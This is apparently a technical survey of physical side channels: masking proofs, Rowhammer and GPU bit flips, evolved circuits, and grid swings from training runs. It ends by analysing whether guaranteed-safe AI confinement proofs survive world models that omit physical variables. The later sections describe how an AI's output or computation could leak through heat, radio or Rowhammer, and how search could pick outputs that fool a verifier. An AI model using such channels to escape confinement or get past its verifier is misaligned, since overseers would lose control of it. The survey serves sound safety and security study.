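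The reduction is more useful for explaining when masking works. Each reading must depend on only one operation, and the noise in different readings must be independent. There must also be enough noise, and more shares require more of it because they give an attacker more operations to measure. When these conditions hold, Balasch and colleagues explain, each extra share multiplies the number of measurements an attack needs by roughly the variance of the noise. If that variance is 100 times the signal's, one more share means about 100 times as many measurements. But if share *b* overwrites share *a* in a register, a single reading depends on both and this advantage disappears.

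### Checking a program on a processor's circuit

Masked software adds a difficulty because the programmer doesn't control which values follow each other inside the processor. The tool Coco simulates a program on the processor's circuit and uses a logic solver to check whether transitions or glitches could combine the shares. The same project also produced a hardened version of the Ibex processor, with extra gates that block signals that could otherwise mix.

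*aLEAKator* (Amiot, Meunier and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does similar checks on five processors. The tool found a real case of one share overwriting another on Arm's Cortex-M4. The program loads the first share, then the address of the second share, and then the second share itself. The address travels on a different set of wires from the shares, so the second share directly follows the first on the data bus.

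Another leak depended on how the assembler encoded an instruction. The Cortex-M4 has 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the instruction that puts a constant in a register. The ISA defines the same effect for both, but the 32-bit version left old data on one input of the arithmetic unit, and that data later combined with a share. Using the 16-bit version prevented the leak.

Storing the shares in separate registers isn't always safe either. When the processor selects a register to read, a glitch in the selector can briefly mix the contents of two registers.

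Whether a masked program passes verification depends heavily on the leakage model. Amiot and colleagues improved a masked AES program until their tool found no leak in any of its 10,113 cycles on a Cortex-M3, counting only the values on wires. When they included glitches and transitions, the tool flagged 8,329 cycles. Some of these may be false alarms, because the tool flags any cycle it cannot prove safe. They improved two smaller programs until the tool flagged no cycles even with glitches and transitions included. They then recorded 500,000 power traces on each of two chips and found no leak in these improved programs. In the cycle-by-cycle comparisons, every leak they measured was in a cycle that the tool had flagged.

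The result of a masking check also depends on how many bits each probe covers. Suppose a device masks a byte by either leaving it alone or inverting all eight bits, at random. Each masked bit is then random, so a check of single bits detects no leak. But anyone who sees the whole masked byte can narrow the secret down to two values. Amiot and colleagues therefore want every proof to state the width of its probes.

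### Power contracts

Checking the whole processor for every program is slow, so Bloem, Gigerl and colleagues (2022) proposed *Power Contracts*, which resemble timing contracts but describe what each instruction may leak through power. The hardware proof covers the processor's netlist, the list of its gates and connections. A manufacturer can supply the contract and keep the netlist secret.

The researchers proved such a contract for Ibex. Reineke notes that the proof relies on a manually defined mapping between the processor's state and the contract's.

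The leakage models that the paper's subtitle calls "provably complete" were complete only for the effects that the researchers had modelled. *Closing the Gap* (2024) describes the omission of glitches from earlier contracts as a "considerable gap" between the models and real attackers, and extends the contracts to cover glitches as well as transitions. The checks by Amiot and colleagues also include both effects, but not coupling.

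Stronger models have not replaced the original probing model. Masking is now important for quantum-resistant methods such as Kyber. Several 2026 proofs about hardware for the number-theoretic transform (NTT), a central step in these methods, still use simple probes. *Fresh Masking Makes NTT Pipelines Composable* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs for an attacker who reads one wire per cycle, and expressly excludes glitches and transitions. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026) describes extending its proof to glitches as an open problem. The theorem in *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (2026) also assumes a single probe, along with perfectly uniform masks and independent random inputs. A designer cannot rely on such a proof alone for a chip whose glitches an attacker can measure.

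### Testing the finished device

Even a proof that includes glitches doesn't establish that a physical chip matches its model, so engineers also measure the chip. In the common *leakage detection test*, they record power traces for one fixed input and for random inputs, in mixed order. At each moment in the traces, they compare the two averages:

> *t* = difference between the averages ÷ √(*v*<sub>1</sub>/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>/*n*<sub>2</sub>)

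Here *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are the variances of the two groups, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of traces. (This *t* is unrelated to the number of probes.) If masking works, the averages should differ only by chance. Engineers usually suspect a leak if *t* goes above 4.5 or below −4.5, which happens by chance about 0.001% of the time at any one point in a trace. A trace with 5 million points would therefore produce about 50 false alarms. Balasch and colleagues used a threshold of 5 instead, after comparing random groups of traces to see how large *t* could get without a leak.

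The test doesn't require a theory of how the chip leaks, so it is a good check on the models. But a pass is much weaker than a proof.

*The leak may be too small to detect with the number of traces recorded.* With 10,000 traces split equally and a threshold of 5, the averages have to differ by about 10% of the noise's standard deviation before *t* is likely to reach the threshold. With 500,000 traces and a threshold of 4.5, a difference of about 1.3% of the standard deviation is enough. An attacker who records many millions of traces can use smaller differences than either test would detect.

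*The leak may not affect the averages.* On a chip that leaks transitions, three-share masking guarantees only first-order security, and Balasch and colleagues found second-order leaks in their three-share programs on the smart-card processor. Finding these leaks can require combining measurements from two points in a trace, and a trace with a million points has about 500 billion pairs. They didn't test pairs on their second processor because it would have taken too much computation.

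The test covers only what the engineers measured. A different fixed input or antenna position might reveal a leak that the test missed.

A failed test is not conclusive either, because some of the leaks it detects may be useless to an attacker.

Evaluators estimate how much an attacker could learn by building a statistical model of the chip's leakage, but the model can be incomplete. *Complete Leakage Modelling for Responsibly Engineered Simulators* discusses ELMO, a power simulator whose developers estimate that it captures over 80% of one processor's data-dependent power use. ELMO includes only part of the processor's hidden state, so a program could look safe in the simulator but leak through the state that ELMO omits.

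*Leakage certification* tries to bound this kind of error. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) cites a 2019 paper on the subject, *Leakage Certification Revisited*. One way to get a lower bound is to test the evaluator's model on new traces. An attacker could extract the same information about the secret as the model does, so the chip leaks at least that much. For an upper bound, the evaluator can build a model directly from the observed frequencies and score it on the traces used to build it. On average, this overstates the leakage, but by less as the number of traces grows. If the bounds are close together, the evaluator's model misses little of the information in those measurements. The bounds don't apply to signals the evaluator never recorded.

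## Physical effects outside a program's permitted outputs, and how to bound them

The leaks described so far matter only if someone measures them. A program can also change things it has no permission to change, which violates the integrity form of noninterference and can do damage even if nobody measures the change.

### Rowhammer

A computer's main memory, DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. It arranges the cells in rows and groups the rows into sections called banks. To read anything in a row, the memory opens the whole row and copies it into a buffer. It must close that row before opening another in the same bank. The cells slowly lose their charge, so the memory refreshes every row at least once every 32 to 64 milliseconds.

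Opening and closing a row of memory makes the cells in neighbouring rows lose charge faster. If a program does this often enough before the next refresh, some of the neighbouring bits flip. Yoongu Kim and colleagues described this effect, now called Rowhammer, in 2014. *RowHammer* (2016), a summary of their paper, reports such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, which came from three major manufacturers.

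Newer memory is easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the first bit flips took 139,000 openings of a row in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in low-power LPDDR4. A memory bank can open a row about every 45 nanoseconds, so a program that alternates between two rows opens each one about every 90 nanoseconds. At that rate, each row reaches 4,800 openings in less than half a millisecond and 139,000 in about 12.5 milliseconds.

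According to *RowHammer* (2019), accessing one memory address should have no unintended side effects on data at other addresses. The ISA and the model behind seL4's integrity proof both assume this property, but it fails on vulnerable memory. There, a program can alter another program's data just by repeatedly reading its own, and the kernel doesn't stop it because every access is legal.

Rowhammer is a more serious problem for a proof than a power leak is, because it flips a bit that the proof's model includes and predicts will stay the same.

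One could repair the model by adding a counter for each row and allowing nearby bits to flip once the counter passes a threshold. This would be a sound overapproximation if the threshold were low enough for every chip and the model covered every row the effect can reach. A proof of integrity would then have to show that the system refreshes the neighbours in time or never puts two users' data in nearby rows.

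According to *Retrospective* (2023), the industry has changed both memory chips and their controllers. Since DDR4, many chips have tracked the rows that programs open most often and refreshed the neighbouring rows early. The tracker can follow only a limited number of rows, so attackers open decoy rows to overload it.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. GPU memory takes about four times as long to respond as ordinary memory, so a simple attack program could open rows only about 100,000 times in each refresh period. By running many threads in parallel, the researchers came close to the maximum of about 500,000. They flipped eight bits in the four banks they tested.

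Flipping one bit in each of five image-recognition networks reduced their accuracy by 56% to 80%. The networks stored their weights as 16-bit numbers, in which some bits form an exponent. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. The attacker needed only ordinary user rights on a GPU shared with the victim.

The attack assumed that the GPU's error correction was off. Nvidia recommended turning it on, because it repairs any single flipped bit in a small group of bytes and detects two. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then found a way to open the target rows more often than the decoys. On four Nvidia GPUs with error correction off, they caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the 2025 attack.

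Error correction fails when two or more flips land in the same group, and the number of pairs sharing a group grows with the square of the number of flips. If flips land at random in groups of 16 bytes, 16 flips per gigabyte would produce roughly one pair per 500,000 gigabytes. Also at random, the 2026 rates would produce about 335 pairs in the memory the researchers tested, and they found 387. They also found two triples, which error correction can treat as single errors and repair wrongly.

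With error correction on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour. The researchers also used the attack to gain full control of the computer. Error correction had looked sufficient because bit flips were rare, but it had never been tested against an attacker who could cause thousands of times more of them.

### Evolved circuits

Rowhammer attackers know which physical effect they are exploiting, but a search process can exploit such effects without any information about physics. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) showed this with a reprogrammable chip, whose cells can each perform a simple logical function and connect to their neighbours. Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure 100 cells to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, without a clock or any outside components. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, but the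 circuit had to measure periods about 100,000 times longer.

The algorithm started with 50 random configurations. It loaded each one onto the real chip, scored it only on its output voltage, and combined and mutated the best ones. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, it had a circuit that seemed to work perfectly.

Thompson traced every wired path to the output, assuming that every input to a cell might matter. About half the cells had no such path. Thompson then held cells at constant values and found that the circuit needed only 32 of them, including some with no wired path to the output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding it constant severely degraded the circuit's performance.

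Tracing the wires amounts to a noninterference argument in which a cell is the protected input and the output pin is the observer. The argument was cautious and correct for the circuit diagram, but it did not hold for the chip itself. Thompson suspected that the cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

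Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) describes an attempt by Layzell to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors. Half of the 20 runs succeeded, but some circuits got high scores without oscillating steadily. They amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, using tracks on the circuit board as the antenna. The signals stayed stable for the 2 milliseconds that each test lasted.

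Other circuits stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench or the oscilloscope used to measure them. When the researchers simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulation failed to oscillate. Bird and Layzell point out that a simulation contains only what its designers think is relevant, which is also true of a world model.

These circuits used radio waves or stray coupling, though nobody intended them to, because the algorithm selected circuits for their performance on real hardware and these effects improved it. The experiments involved tiny circuits without normal engineering safeguards, so they don't show how often a larger system would do the same.

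### Training runs and the electricity grid

AI training has a much larger physical side effect. Thousands of GPUs compute in step and then wait while they exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an Nvidia H100's power use drops by 80% within milliseconds when this exchange begins. If 50,000 H100s drawing their rated 700 watts each all dropped by that much together, demand would fall by 28 megawatts, then rise again when computation resumed.

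In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia (2025) analysed data from large training runs. They write that power swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. Most of the variation they measured was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, close to frequencies at which parts of a grid naturally oscillate. Long transmission lines can resonate below 1 Hz and neighbouring generators between about 1 and 2.5 Hz. The shafts of large turbines resonate from about 7 Hz upwards, and prolonged vibration can damage them.

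In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida set off a grid oscillation that stopped only when operators disconnected the unit. Its power was swinging by about 200 megawatts. Choukse and colleagues warn that the synchronised part of a large training run's power draw could swing by much more.

Grid operators have already seen the effect of computing workloads. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes power swings at about 0.4 Hz on the network of Dominion, a Virginia utility. A year of measurements showed that the swings came from the workload, though they had first looked like a grid instability. The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026) reports that rapid swings are also wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems early.

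A training program can produce the correct weights and still disturb a turbine many kilometres away. Operators can reduce the disturbance in software or hardware. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a program that gives GPUs unneeded matrix multiplications whenever their activity drops. This keeps power demand steady and slows training by less than 5%, but wastes energy. Like the padding in time protection, it hides gaps by filling them.

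EasyRider instead adds power-supply hardware to each rack, which turns the sudden 80% drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds. This smoothing works much better on fast changes than slow ones. A simple filter with a time constant of 10 seconds shrinks a 0.4 Hz swing to about 4% of its size, but lets through about 85% of a swing that repeats every 100 seconds. This protects a turbine well, but a program could still send a signal by varying its power use slowly.

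### Shielding and Shannon's formula

No physical computer satisfies exact noninterference if everything around it counts as the observer, because some heat, current or radiation always gets out. Engineers therefore weaken each effect and measure what is left. They put equipment in metal enclosures, filter the cables that leave it, and keep outsiders at a distance. NATO's emission-security standards, known as TEMPEST, have three levels of protection, for eavesdroppers about 1, 20 or 100 metres away. A machine in the middle of a large guarded site can therefore radiate more than one beside a public street.

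Engineers measure attenuation, the weakening of a signal, in decibels. Every 10 decibels of attenuation divides the signal's power by ten. In open space, power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver at 100 metres gets 40 decibels less than one at 1 metre.

Claude Shannon's formula from 1948 converts a weak signal into a data rate:

> *C* = *B* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *S*/*N*)

*C* is the channel's capacity, the highest rate in bits per second at which anyone can send data through it reliably. *B* is the bandwidth in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the signal power divided by the noise power. The formula assumes normally distributed noise whose power is spread evenly over the bandwidth.

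Suppose a hidden sender has 20 kHz of bandwidth, about the range of a microphone, and the noise is a million times stronger than the signal. Then *C* is 20,000 × log<sub>2</sub>(1.000001), or about 0.029 bits per second. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key takes about 2.5 hours.

| Extra attenuation | *S*/*N* | Bits per second | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.029 | 2.5 hours |
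| 10 decibels | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.0029 | 25 hours |
| 30 decibels | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 0.000029 | 103 days |
| 60 decibels | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 0.000000029 | 281 years |

The capacity never reaches zero, which is why Lampson warned that reducing an effect doesn't close a channel. But a low enough rate can still protect a secret. If the system replaces its key every day, 30 decibels of extra attenuation limits the sender to about 2.5 bits of each key. Larger secrets also take longer to send, and a gigabyte would take about 8,800 years even with no extra attenuation.

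These figures hold only for the assumed receiver. An eavesdropper can gain back 30 decibels by moving from 32 metres away to 1 metre, or by using a sufficiently better antenna. The sender may also have other channels, and their capacities add up. Mordechai Guri and colleagues have reported several from computers with no network connection: up to 480 bits per second by radio from a display cable, 900 bits per hour by fan noise, and 8 bits per hour by heat.

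### Approximate noninterference and leakage in bits

Noninterference can be relaxed to allow effects that never quite disappear. The 2020 survey *Quantitative Aspects of Programming Languages and Systems over the past 2<sup>4</sup> years* notes that researchers compare a system's behaviours using exact or approximate equivalences. In one approximate version, changing the protected input can change the probability of anything the observer might see by at most a small number, ε. If a secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and ε is 0.01, an observer can guess it correctly at most 50.5% of the time.

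The guarantee weakens as an observer takes more measurements. Suppose the secret shifts a measurement by 0.025 standard deviations of the noise, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.01. An observer who averages 10,000 independent measurements can guess the secret correctly 89% of the time. A claim of approximate noninterference therefore needs a limit on the number of observations as well as a value for ε.

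*Quantitative information flow* measures leakage in bits instead. *Quantifying Opacity* (2013) describes work that treats a leaking system as a noisy channel and measures the leak by the channel's capacity or by mutual information, which is how much an observation reveals about the secret on average. The prover then has to show that a program leaks at most *q* bits, a problem that *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) defines formally. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) proves that for five measures of leakage, a bound of zero is equivalent to noninterference, provided every input is possible.

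Setting a limit in bits makes it possible to judge systems that have to leak some information. If a cash machine checks a random guess at a four-digit PIN, its answer reveals on average about 0.0015 bits of the PIN's 13.3 bits. The machine therefore violates strict noninterference but stays within a limit of 0.01 bits per guess.

However, average leakage can be low even when a single leak would be disastrous. A device that reveals an entire 256-bit key once in a million uses, and nothing the rest of the time, leaks about 0.00026 bits per use on average, which makes it safer than the PIN check by this measure. Anyone who relies on a bound on average leakage should also check how much the worst single observation could reveal.

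As in ordinary noninterference, how much a system leaks depends on the observer. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) defines *observed leakage*, which depends on what the observer can distinguish, so a limit on leakage through timing does not limit leakage through radio. For a physical signal, the amount of leakage also has to come from measurements, which have the same limits as the leakage tests on chips.

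### When a small effect is enough

A limit in bits helps protect secrets but does little to limit damage. GPUHammer made a neural network almost useless by changing one bit. A limit on physical side effects has to account for how large a change the program can cause and how the affected system will respond.

In digital circuits, designers normally keep each gate's transistors fully on or off, so a slight change in voltage disappears at the next gate. If the coupling between two parts of a chip always stays below the limit for changes that disappear this way, the bits can satisfy exact noninterference even though the voltages don't. Thompson's circuit didn't always keep its transistors fully on or off, so faint influences could matter. Rowhammer exceeds this limit by adding up many small disturbances before the next refresh removes them.

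Small pushes can also add up through resonance, when they repeat at a system's natural frequency. In *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a 1-gigawatt data centre connected to grids of different strengths. On the weakest grid in the main comparison, the damping ratio of one oscillation, a measure of how quickly the oscillation dies away, fell from 0.227 to 0.150. In a simple resonance, pushes at the natural frequency have about 1/(2 × damping ratio) times the effect of a constant push of the same size. A swing in demand at that frequency would therefore have about 3.3 times the effect of a constant change of the same size, up from 2.2 times, although the simulated grid remained stable.

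A few grid companies now set limits of this kind. According to Cheerla, Southern Company limits the oscillations in a facility's power to 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz and 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 Hz, measured in steps of 0.1 Hz where the facility joins the grid. The rule lets the facility affect the grid but specifies what may change, where, at what frequencies and by how much, so engineers can check it with instruments. This seems a better way to bound a physical side effect than claiming there is none.

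Judging whether 10 megawatts is low enough requires a model of the grid and everything connected to it, and the evidence supporting the data-centre part of that model is weak. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents and found only two comparisons of a standard data-centre model with measured events. Both found a mismatch when the model used its default settings. Cheerla found no case in which a model of a particular facility, fixed in advance, correctly predicted a new disturbance.

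Checking one facility at a time isn't enough either. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a power line in the region around Northern Virginia led data centres to switch to backup power. This raised the voltage on the network, which made more of them switch, until the grid had lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand. A model of each site alone, or only of its response to low voltage, could not have predicted the switches caused by high voltage.

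In 2026 NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, issued the alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. It tells grid companies to check their models of computing facilities and install recorders to capture how the facilities behave during faults. The companies must report their progress, but the alert does not make the measures mandatory.

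## Proving an AI output confined when the world model omits physical variables

Grid companies use models to judge how a data centre will affect the grid, but have little evidence that those models match real facilities. Proving an AI's output confined poses a similar problem on a larger scale, because the world model has to cover everything the output might affect outside its permitted channel.

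### What the world model has to cover

Besides requiring the world model to cover every effect relevant to the safety specification, Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to building one from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Suppose the radio field around a server varies with the AI's output. A proof could miss this at most levels, for different reasons:

| Level | World model | Why a proof might miss the radio field |
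|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the AI's design | Nobody has stated what the output can affect |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings people cannot inspect | The training data contained no radio measurements |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have written | The human-written models omit radio too |
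| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts did not think of radio |
| 4 | Formally verified sound abstractions of fundamental physics | The abstraction treats states with different fields as the same |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing is missed, but the output has outside effects in some possible worlds, so the proof fails |

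Level 4 depends on the idea of a *sound abstraction*. Let *f* be the real dynamics, which give the probabilities of the next real state. The model has coarser states with their own dynamics, *g*, and a relation *a* links each real state to the coarse states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

> *f* followed by *a* ≼ *a* followed by *g*

The left side describes the state after a real step, and the right side gives the result of a model step from the description of the starting state. The symbol ≼ means that the model must allow whatever is on the left.

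For example, a model might describe a server room's temperature only as "between 20 and 30 °C" and predict that it will stay in that range. The prediction is correct if the room warms from 24.3 to 25.1 °C, but the abstraction is unsound if the room could ever reach 30.4 °C from a temperature within the range.

A world model, as formally defined, can return a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can leave open which temperature in the range occurs and how often.

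### The output and the work of computing it

An AI affects the world both through its output and through the computation that produces it. The output lights up a screen, starts a motor or travels over a network. The computation draws current, warms the room and makes the processor emit electromagnetic radiation.

To isolate the effects of the output, one could let the computation finish, replace the output just before its release, and see what changes. In a language model, these effects are harder to separate from those of the computation, because the model uses each word to compute the next. The radio signals that Alhalawani and colleagues recorded came from the calculation that selects each word. Replacing a word after it is selected would not change the signals from its own selection, but would change the signals that follow.

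A verifier in a guaranteed-safe system checks an output before releasing it, but by then the computation that produced the output has already happened. A program could use Rowhammer to flip bits in someone else's memory and then produce a correct, harmless answer. The verifier would have no reason to reject the answer, and rejecting it would not restore the bits.

Dalrymple and colleagues' requirement refers to the effects of the AI system, which includes its computation, but their formal definition describes an AI only by its *policy*, which specifies the AI's actions for each history of observations and actions. Two programs that always choose the same actions have the same policy, even if one draws twice as much power. To cover the effects of computing, a modeller has to add something like power draw to the actions or to the world's state.

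### Confinement as the absence of a causal effect

Noninterference can also be defined in terms of cause and effect. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) wanted to find out, without seeing websites' code, how the sites use visitors' data. They used Judea Pearl's definition of a causal effect, in which *X* has an effect on *Y*, with *Z* held fixed, if setting *X* to two different values can give *Y* different probabilities.

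They proved that a system has interference exactly when its protected inputs have a causal effect on what the observer sees, for some fixed values of the other inputs. Claiming that an AI's output is confined therefore means claiming that a different output, with all other inputs to the system unchanged, would not have changed the probability of anything the observer sees.

This makes it easier to tell which variables a world model can safely omit. Suppose *A* is the first bit of the AI's output. It affects a server's power draw *P*, in watts, which affects the room's temperature *T*:

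> *P* = 100 + 50*A*
>
> *T* = 20 + 0.04*P*

The room is at 24 °C when *A* is 0 and 26 °C when *A* is 1. A modeller can remove *P* by substituting the first equation into the second, which gives *T* = 24 + 2*A*. The model no longer includes power but still predicts the temperature correctly for either output. The omission is harmless if the observer sees only temperature.

But a modeller who has never thought about power might write *T* = 24 plus some random variation due to the weather. Omitting power also removes the link between the output and the temperature, so a proof based on this model would have the false conclusion that the output has no effect on the room.

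Even the careful substitution leaves a gap if the observer is supposed to be everything outside the screen, because the output must then not affect power draw. The substitution would leave no such gap for a safety specification about overheating.

Whether interference exists also depends on what counts as part of the system. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of Google passing a visitor's data to an advertiser, who then changes the instructions it gives Google about which ads to show. Google and the advertiser together have interference even if Google alone does not. An AI's output could likewise affect the outside world through the responses of its users or cooling system, so a proof about the AI alone would not be enough.

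### An argument in four premises

The case against relying on a confinement certificate has four premises:

1. The theorem covers only the variables in the world model.
2. Computing and releasing an output changes other physical variables.
3. Some of those changes reach people, machines or other things that matter.
4. A search process, or an AI that intends to, can find outputs that exploit these paths.

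The theorem's limit and the existence of other physical changes are enough to show that a valid certificate may not hold in the real world. The remaining premises are needed to show that this gap is dangerous.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues for the first premise with the example of the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that bugs in its software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not break. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, according to one analysis. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the chance of failure only from about 50% to 40%.

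Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but disagrees with critics about whether the model can be good enough.

Dickson doubts that such a proof is feasible because the most serious threats involve human bodies and minds. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell covered only 20 minutes of the cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann replies that a proof can avoid most of this detail. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins can get it through a human cell's membrane. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a whole body.

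Confinement allows a similar shortcut. If nothing that crosses the wall of a room depends on the AI's output, nothing beyond the wall can depend on it either, so the modeller doesn't need to understand the people outside. Dickson's objection about complexity is therefore weaker against confinement than against a general promise that an AI will do no harm. The modeller still has to account for everything that can cross the wall, including heat, sound, radio waves and the current in the power cable.

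Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the machine described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These could show that a chip is genuine and unaltered, but a genuine chip can still leak through an effect its model omits, as masked chips did through glitches. This seems to be Dickson's strongest objection to a confinement proof.

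### Deriving the model from physics

A Level 4 world model would address the second premise by including every relevant physical effect. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physics is accurate enough for this, since the phenomena it can't yet explain, such as quantum gravity, appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would also have to keep the system within the conditions where current physics is known to work.

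They acknowledge that the computation would be immense and suggest building the model in layers, as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. But engineers choose such approximations for particular purposes, so layers that are adequate for one specification may omit a variable that matters for another. For example, a model of airflow can predict a server's temperature well while ignoring its radio emissions.

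Even with a perfect physical model, a designer could not prove exact confinement for an ordinary computer, because some heat, current or radiation always gets out. The designer would instead have to limit how much gets out or how much information it carries.

The framework's designers cite Rowhammer research to show that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the hardware. To counter such attacks, they propose building sensors, memory and processors with physics-based proofs, and combining these parts into larger verified systems. This would help most where the system's designer controls all the components.

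### A temperature that stays within bounds

Ammann's main reply to critics is that a model can use sound overapproximation. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody knows the exact temperature.

Suppose that in a model the server room stays between 20 and 30 °C whatever the AI outputs. In the earlier example, the room is at 24 °C if the first bit of the output is 0 and 26 °C if it is 1. The model is correct in both cases, so a proof that the equipment will not overheat is valid. Yet the output has changed something outside the screen, the room's temperature, and anyone with a thermometer can read the bit from it.

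The result of a confinement proof depends on how the modeller defines the observer and the property:

| What the observer sees in the model | Property | Can the prover establish it? | Is it true of the real room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the temperature is between 20 and 30 °C | Any two outputs give the same view | Yes | Yes, but a thermometer reveals the bit |
| The exact temperature | Any two outputs give the same view | No, because the model allows different temperatures | No |
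| The exact temperature | Every temperature is possible with every output | Yes | No |

The unspecified temperature causes the same problem as the unspecified current in the 2-tick circuit. The property that requires the exact temperature to match fails even if the real room always stays at exactly 25 °C, while the lenient property in the last row holds even if the room leaks.

The range limits how much information the temperature can carry. A thermometer with half-degree resolution can distinguish about 20 temperatures between 20 and 30 °C, so one reading reveals at most log<sub>2</sub>(20), or about 4.3 bits. With a range of 1 degree, the limit would be 1 bit. The designer must also bound the number of readings to limit the total information revealed.

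To prove that the temperature reveals nothing, the designer could make the server draw constant power and then show that no other path connects the output to the temperature.

Physical limits have the same strengths and weaknesses as the temperature range. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes using hardware to bound an AI's speed, force and reach, because software specifications of concepts such as harm will always be incomplete. For example, a circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, whatever the software does. This protects against large effects that the world model did not predict, but the current can still vary with the output below the breaker's limit.

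### Which effects matter

The third premise is true of some systems. Rowhammer can change another program's data, and swings in a data centre's power use can disturb generators. But most physical effects of an AI's output are tiny, and many disappear. Exaggerating them could lead someone to conclude that no computer is safe to run.

A claim that the output affects nothing outside the screen may be stricter than safety requires. A two-degree temperature change in an empty, locked room would violate it, even though nobody can measure the change or learn anything from it. The designer could instead list the people and equipment that need protection and show that any effect on them stays below a harmful level.

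This approach is harder in chaotic systems, where small differences grow. A difference of a billionth of a degree that doubled every day would exceed one degree after 30 days. An AI's waste heat might therefore alter the weather some weeks later, and no practical world model could rule this out. But the AI could not use its heat to control the weather, for instance to choose a storm over a sunny day, unless it could predict the result.

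A useful confinement claim should therefore have a time limit and concern effects that someone could predict or exploit. Ammann narrows the scope further, recommending guaranteed-safe AI for fields with solid scientific knowledge and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as managing electrical grids or supply chains. Ammann considers open-ended conversation a poor fit because nobody knows how to specify its safety formally.

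### Outputs chosen by search

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI meets its specification for *n* steps in the model. The AI should then meet it in the real world with probability at least

> (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>

With ε = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, the guaranteed probability is only 0.37. Raising it to 0.99 over the same number of steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. Shortening the deployment to 10 steps also gives 0.99, with ε still at 0.001. The framework lets operators limit deployments this way by shutting an AI down after a fixed period unless it passes verification again.

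The formula applies only if ε holds for the outputs the AI actually chooses. Suppose the model wrongly classifies one in 1,000 randomly picked outputs as safe. At each step, the AI compares 1,000 independent candidates and prefers any that exploits such an error, perhaps because the forbidden shortcut earns a higher score. The chance that at least one candidate does so is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 63%. Over ten steps, the chance of avoiding all such errors is about 1 in 22,000, compared with 99% if the AI picked one output at random at each step.

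The verifier would not stop this, because each of these outputs satisfies the specification in the model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes the same general problem, in which optimisation can favour actions whose results the world model predicts too optimistically. To use the formula safely, an evaluator has to measure errors on outputs chosen by an equally strong search, or prove a bound that holds for every output.

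An omitted physical variable is worse than an occasional error. If the model has no link from the output to the radio field, it is wrong about that link at every step, so ε is 1 and the bound is 0 for a claim that includes the field.

An AI is more likely to exploit physical effects missing from the world model when real-world results influence its training or its choice of outputs. Thompson's evolved circuit exploited stray physical coupling because the algorithm scored each candidate on a real chip. A search run entirely inside a world model that omits radio gets no reward for using radio.

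Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI can carry out dangerous plans reliably only if the world is predictable enough to model. This is plausible for a long plan that the AI works out in advance. But Thompson's algorithm found useful physical effects by trial and error, without predicting them, so success does not prove that anyone has an adequate model.

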